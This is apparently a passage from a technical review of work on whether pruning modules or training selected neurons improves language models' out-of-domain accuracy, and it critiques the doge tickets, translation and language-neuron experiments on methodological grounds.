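The reported p-value of 0.0332 is another reason for caution. Under the usual permutation formula with 300 random sets, it means that nine of them did at least as much damage as the selected set, since (1 + 9)/301 = 0.0332. So a few random sets probably raised perplexity by 8% or more, even though the average change was close to zero. Such uneven damage would mean that a few dimensions matter far more than the rest, and that a random set does harm mainly when it happens to include one of them.

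Comparing the selected dimensions with others of similar size would show whether invariance itself makes them important. But even if domain-general dimensions are useful, domain-specific ones may not be harmful. To test for harm, Yan and colleagues would also have to remove the most domain-specific dimensions of the same size and check whether the model improved on a domain not used in the selection.

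## Pruning or selective training for better out-of-domain accuracy

Pruning followed by retraining may help where ablation alone does not, because the remaining parts can adjust. Yang and colleagues took this approach with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Other researchers keep every neuron but train only a selected few.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) proposes that a large network contains much smaller subnetworks that could have learned the task about as well on their own. These subnetworks are called winning tickets because their starting weights happen to suit the task.

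*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) states the idea formally. Let $\theta_0$ be the network's starting weights and $m$ a mask with a 0 or a 1 for each weight. A ticket is the network

$$f(x;\, m \odot \theta_0)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. To find a ticket, researchers train the full network, remove some of its weights, return the others to their values in $\theta_0$, and train again. In image classification, tickets with only 10–20% of the original weights matched or exceeded the full network's validation accuracy.

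The lottery ticket method also works on BERT, even though its starting weights for fine-tuning come from pretraining and are not random. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reports subnetworks, or "tickets", that match the full model with 40% to 90% of the weights removed, depending on the task, and that do better than subnetworks pruned at random. These results are on standard benchmarks, and a ticket that matches the full model on them could still do better or worse than the full model on an unseen domain.

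### How the doge ticket method works

Yang and colleagues changed the rule for deciding what to remove. Their method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on all the training domains.
2. For each domain, measure how strongly the loss depends on each attention head and each feed-forward block.
3. Average each module's results over the domains and subtract a penalty for differences between them.
4. Remove the modules with the lowest scores until the model reaches a chosen sparsity, which is the proportion removed.
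5. Return the remaining modules to their pretrained weights and fine-tune again on the same domains.

For step 2, they multiply a module's output by a mask variable $\xi$, which equals 1 in the normal model. Setting it to 0 would delete the module, so the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\xi$ gives an estimate of what deletion would do. The module's importance in domain $d$ is the average size of this gradient over the domain's examples:

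$$I_d = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial \xi}\right|$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of examples in the domain and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on example $i$.

The domain-general score combines the mean and variance of $I_d$ over the training domains:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean}_d(I_d) - \lambda\,\text{Var}_d(I_d)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the score is the module's average importance, which Yang and colleagues use to choose ordinary winning tickets. A larger $\lambda$ penalises modules that matter more in some domains than in others. The table shows an example with three invented modules and four domains.

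| Module | Importance in the four domains | Variance | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.225 | −0.24 |
| R | 0.08, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0012 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

With $\lambda = 0$, Q ranks above P. With any $\lambda$ above about 0.53, P ranks above Q, as intended.

The result for R is less welcome. R matters in only one domain, and hardly matters there, yet with $\lambda = 10$ the method removes Q first. Yang and colleagues say their method first removes modules with low average importance and high variance. But importance is never negative, so with four domains the variance can't be more than three times the square of the mean. A module with a low mean therefore always has a low variance, and the penalty falls mainly on important modules. The method would remove Q even before a module with no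 influence in any domain, which scores 0.

The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the gradients. If every importance in the table were a hundred times smaller, $\lambda = 10$ would leave Q ahead of P. Yang and colleagues normalise head importance within each layer, which fixes its scale, but they don't mention doing this for feed-forward blocks. If they ranked heads and blocks in a single list, the order may partly reflect this difference in normalisation.

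The score also can't identify modules that do harm, even in the training domains, because the formula takes an absolute value. A module gets the same score whether removing it would reduce the loss or increase it by an equal amount.

### Accuracy on unseen domains

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. For sentiment, they used the three Amazon splits mentioned earlier. For natural language inference, they trained on five MNLI genres, including fiction and travel guides, and tested on five others, including letters and face-to-face conversation. For recognising names of people, places and organisations, they trained on four OntoNotes genres, such as newswire, and tested on two others, telephone conversation and web text.

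They compared doge tickets with ordinary fine-tuning, winning tickets, random tickets and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that removes nothing. IRM looks for internal representations that allow the same output layer to be the best choice in every training domain. In its usual form, it minimises

$$\sum_d \left[\mathcal{L}_d(f) + \beta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d(w f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

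where $f$ is the model's output, $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the loss in domain $d$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $w$ rescales the output. If a cue is reliable for film reviews but misleading for car reviews, a larger $w$ would reduce the loss on films and a smaller one would reduce it on cars. Both gradients are then different from zero, and the penalty discourages the model from using the cue.

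The table gives accuracy in per cent on the unseen domains, except for OntoNotes, where it gives F1. F1 combines the proportion of names the model finds with the proportion of its answers that are correct.

| Model | Amazon A | Amazon B | Amazon C | MNLI | OntoNotes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.8 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 84.8 | 57.2 | 70.8 |
| IRM | 70.4 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 84.3 | 56.3 | 70.8 |
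| Random tickets | 71.4 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.6 | 57.9 | 71.5 |
| Winning tickets | 70.9 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 84.8 | 57.9 | 71.7 |
| Doge tickets | 71.7 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 85.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 |

Doge tickets scored highest in every column and beat BERT by an average of 1.4 points. Average sparsity was 15.0% for doge tickets, 17.5% for winning tickets and 12.8% for random tickets.

With BERT-large on the first Amazon split, accuracy was 73.1% for the full model, 73.5% with IRM, 74.0% for winning tickets and 74.3% for doge tickets. The full BERT-large beat the full BERT-base by 3.3 points, while pruning improved BERT-base by only 1.9. This fits poorly with the idea that these models fail on unseen domains because they have too many parameters, since BERT-large has three times as many as BERT-base and did better.

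The gain on MNLI was only 0.2 points. Yang and colleagues suspected this was because five training genres already gave the model enough variety, so they repeated the experiment with fewer genres.

| Training genres | BERT-base | Winning tickets | Doge tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.6 |

The gain over BERT grew from 0.2 to 0.6 points as the number of genres fell, which fits the paper's explanation. But removing genres also removed about 78,500 training examples per genre, so the gain may have grown because a smaller model helps more when there is less data. Training on five genres with three-fifths of the examples from each would separate the two effects.

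### How much of the gain comes from the domain-general score

Nearly half of the gain came from random tickets, where removing modules at random and retraining raised the average by 0.7 points. Choosing the modules by importance added about 0.3 points, and the variance penalty added the last 0.5. Only the gain from the penalty depends on treating domain-specific modules differently. Doge tickets beat random tickets by just 0.3 points on the first Amazon split, and more than half of their total advantage over random tickets comes from the third split.

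Yang and colleagues also argue that the advantage over IRM shows that pruning domain-specific parameters is better than regularising them. But random tickets, which are chosen without trying to find domain-specific parameters, also beat IRM, by 0.7 points on average.

A more serious concern is that they seem to have chosen each sparsity level by its accuracy on the test domains. They tried 25 levels, and the caption of their results table describes the reported sparsity as the average of the levels that gave the best out-of-domain generalisation. They say they chose checkpoints using development data from the training domains, but they don't say this about sparsity. The released code may settle the question, so anyone repeating the study should check it first.

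Choosing the best result from several sparsity levels raises the reported accuracy even if pruning does nothing, and unpruned BERT had no such choice. The 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base described earlier had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, though on a paraphrase task. If repeated training on these datasets varies by the same amount and five sparsity levels are equally good, the best of five independent runs should score about 0.9 points above their average, which is more than the entire gain from random tickets. Runs at neighbouring levels may be less independent, which would reduce the effect.

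The comparison between kinds of ticket is fairer, because each kind could be tested at the same levels. Doge tickets may still have had an advantage, because Yang and colleagues compared $\lambda$ values of 0, 10, 50 and 100 by accuracy on the unseen domains of the first Amazon split and don't say how they chose the value for the main results.

The doge tickets paper also reports no repeated runs or error bars. If each number in its main table came from a single run, and the standard deviation across runs were 0.80 points, the difference between two averages over five datasets would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, which is about the size of doge tickets' advantage over winning tickets.

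The best evidence for the variance penalty is a plot of accuracy at every sparsity level on the first Amazon split, because it doesn't depend on picking one level. Doge tickets beat winning tickets "most of the time" in both sizes of BERT. However, tickets at neighbouring levels share most of their modules, so the 25 levels provide much less evidence than 25 separate experiments would.

Even a reliable gain would be evidence about modules (attention heads and feed-forward blocks), whereas the pilot study examined neurons. BERT-base has 156 modules, and a single feed-forward block has as many weights as 24 attention heads. Yang and colleagues don't define sparsity precisely, so 15% could mean about 23 modules of any kind or 15% of the weights, which is equivalent to fewer than three feed-forward blocks. Their plots of module importance by domain show that some modules matter mainly for beauty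 products, so domain-specific behaviour seems to exist at the module level.

They chose modules because storing scores for all parameters takes too much memory. That is a reasonable objection to scoring individual weights, but scoring every feed-forward neuron in four domains requires storing only 147,456 numbers, so the same method could test neurons directly. Holding out one training domain would allow the sparsity to be chosen without using the test domains. A further control that removes the most domain-general neurons would show whether the direction of the score matters.

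### Other subnetworks on unseen data

Later research gives little reason to expect that pruning a language model will make it generalise better. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) compares subnetworks of models trained on MNLI and on a set of paired questions. The subnetworks were all within 2–3% of the full model's in-domain accuracy, but their out-of-domain accuracy varied widely. Out-of-domain accuracy fell steadily with more pruning, and no subnetwork with more than 30% removed generalised as well as the full model.

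This does not contradict the gain from doge tickets, whose average sparsity was 15%. The more important difficulty is that subnetworks with nearly equal accuracy on in-domain data can behave very differently on other data. The domain-general score uses only the training domains, so it may miss modules that become important on new data. Nine attention heads appeared in every MNLI subnetwork at sparsities of 50% and 70%, but sharing them was evidently not enough to make the subnetworks generalise alike.

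Other experiments found that pruning choices made using one kind of text can carry over to another. *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (2019) reports that tickets, the subnetworks left after pruning, do not completely overfit to the texts used to find them. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026), researchers used one general dataset to choose which experts to remove from translation models, and translation quality in other domains declined along a similar curve. Zhou and colleagues kept the 90% of expert neurons that were most important across several domains, and their models retained 95–104% of their original performance. These experiments mostly tested how much performance survives pruning, whereas Yang and colleagues claim that the right pruning improves it.

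### Training 1% of neurons for translation

Jiang and colleagues selected which neurons to train and removed none. They fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to translate German or Chinese into English, updating only the weights of the 1% of neurons they call consensus-aligned. The German training data covered computing, law, medicine and subtitles, and the unseen test domain was translations of the Koran. The Chinese training data covered education, spoken language and theses, and the unseen test domains were science and microblogs.

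The main measure of quality was BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a human one. BLEU was an average of 1.3 points higher for German and 1.4 points higher for Chinese than with the best alternative for each model. These averages combine training and unseen domains. The next table gives only the unseen domains, averaged over the three models.

| Training method | Koran | Science | Microblogs |
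|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.2 | 15.2 | 16.9 |
| All parameters | 20.9 | 17.2 | 19.7 |
| 1% of neurons, random | 17.6 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| 1% of neurons, lowest entropy | 17.0 | 15.6 | 18.0 |
| 1% of neurons, consensus-aligned | 20.5 | 19.3 | 21.9 |

Training only the selected neurons beat training all parameters by more than two points on science and microblogs, but was slightly worse on the Koran. It beat training random neurons by a large margin in all three domains, so the choice of neurons seems to matter.

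The random control is strangely weak, though. In LLaMA-2, training random neurons lowered BLEU on computing texts from 38.7 to 25.5, although computing was one of the training domains, but a second measure of translation quality rose from 81.8 to 84.1. Something other than worse translation, such as extra words around the translation, may have caused part of the drop in BLEU.

The comparison with full fine-tuning is also uneven. Jiang and colleagues used 2,000 examples to train the selected neurons and 10,000 to train all parameters. More training can damage out-of-domain performance, so the full model might have done better on science and microblogs with 2,000 examples. The smaller dataset can't fully explain the selected neurons' advantage, because the random and low-entropy neurons were trained on the same dataset.

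The printed selection score favours neurons whose importance changes with the domain, despite the name "consensus-aligned". Choosing neurons by importance alone lowered Llama 3.1's average BLEU over the four German training domains from 51.1 to 43.4. If the code follows the printed formula, training domain-dependent neurons therefore helped. This need not conflict with Yang and colleagues' findings, since freezing the other neurons may have protected general abilities that the unseen domains require. But Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the two selection methods on unseen domains.

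Their prompts each name the domain, for example by telling the model that it specialises in computing texts, so a neuron's importance could vary with the domain name rather than the text to be translated. Repeating the selection with one neutral prompt would show how much the name affects which neurons are selected.

### Training language-specific neurons

Mondal and colleagues found no benefit in a similar experiment on languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 English examples of natural language inference and tested it in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. In some versions, they also trained neurons specific to English, to the test language, or to both. They chose these neurons using Tang and colleagues' entropy score and trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a compact correction to them.

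| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None singled out | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Test language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Random | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

The choice of neurons made almost no difference, but Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the output layer, and they acknowledge that training the attention layers was already effective for this task. The random version added only ten neurons per layer, less than 0.1% of the total, and still reached the same accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that training language-specific neurons adds nothing to this other training, but it doesn't show what training those neurons alone could achieve.

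They also tried fixing the test language's neurons, without training them, at values typical of Wikipedia text in that language. Fixing them at their averages changed Llama's accuracy on inference by −1.0 to +0.4 points. On a Chinese question-answering test, the same intervention reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%, while fixing neurons chosen by a different method raised it to 61%.

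Mondal and colleagues define a neuron's activation as the output of its activation function, which in Llama cannot be lower than about −0.28, yet they report a 5th percentile of −0.79. They must have recorded something else, perhaps the function's input. If they then set neurons' outputs to these values, some neurons had outputs that never occur in normal use. This could explain some of the damage from fixing neurons at low percentiles, but it doesn't affect the fine-tuning results.

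### Why the two experiments differ

The most important difference is probably what the neurons could learn from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained on text from several domains, whereas Mondal and colleagues trained only on English. A neuron that responds to Vietnamese is mostly silent on English text, and a silent neuron learns little. For neuron $j$, the gradient for the vector that it adds to the block's output is

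$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = a_j\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o}$$

where $o$ is the block's output and $a_j$ is the neuron's value. If $a_j$ is close to zero, so is the gradient. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by training a language's neurons on text in that language. But the method would count as adaptation in a study of domains, because it uses data from the target.

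The effect of neuron selection also depends on what else the researchers trained. In the translation experiment, only the selected neurons could change, so a poor selection limited what the model could learn. In the language experiment, the attention layers could learn the task whichever neurons were selected.

The scores used to select neurons may explain part of the difference too. Jiang and colleagues tested an entropy-based selection method like that of Mondal and colleagues, and it did much worse than their own method, even with the same data and all other weights frozen. The entropy-based method selects neurons that fire in few domains, while Jiang and colleagues' method starts with neurons that influence the translation. This suggests that influence on the output is a better guide than firing rates for choosing which neurons to train.

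Neither experiment directly compares domain-general with domain-specific neurons. Researchers could do so by scoring BERT's neurons on four product categories, then selecting equal numbers of general, specific and random neurons with similar influence on the prediction. They could train each group separately on the same reviews from one category, freezing everything else except the output layer. If training the general neurons gave higher accuracy on the other three categories over several runs, that would be evidence for preferring them.
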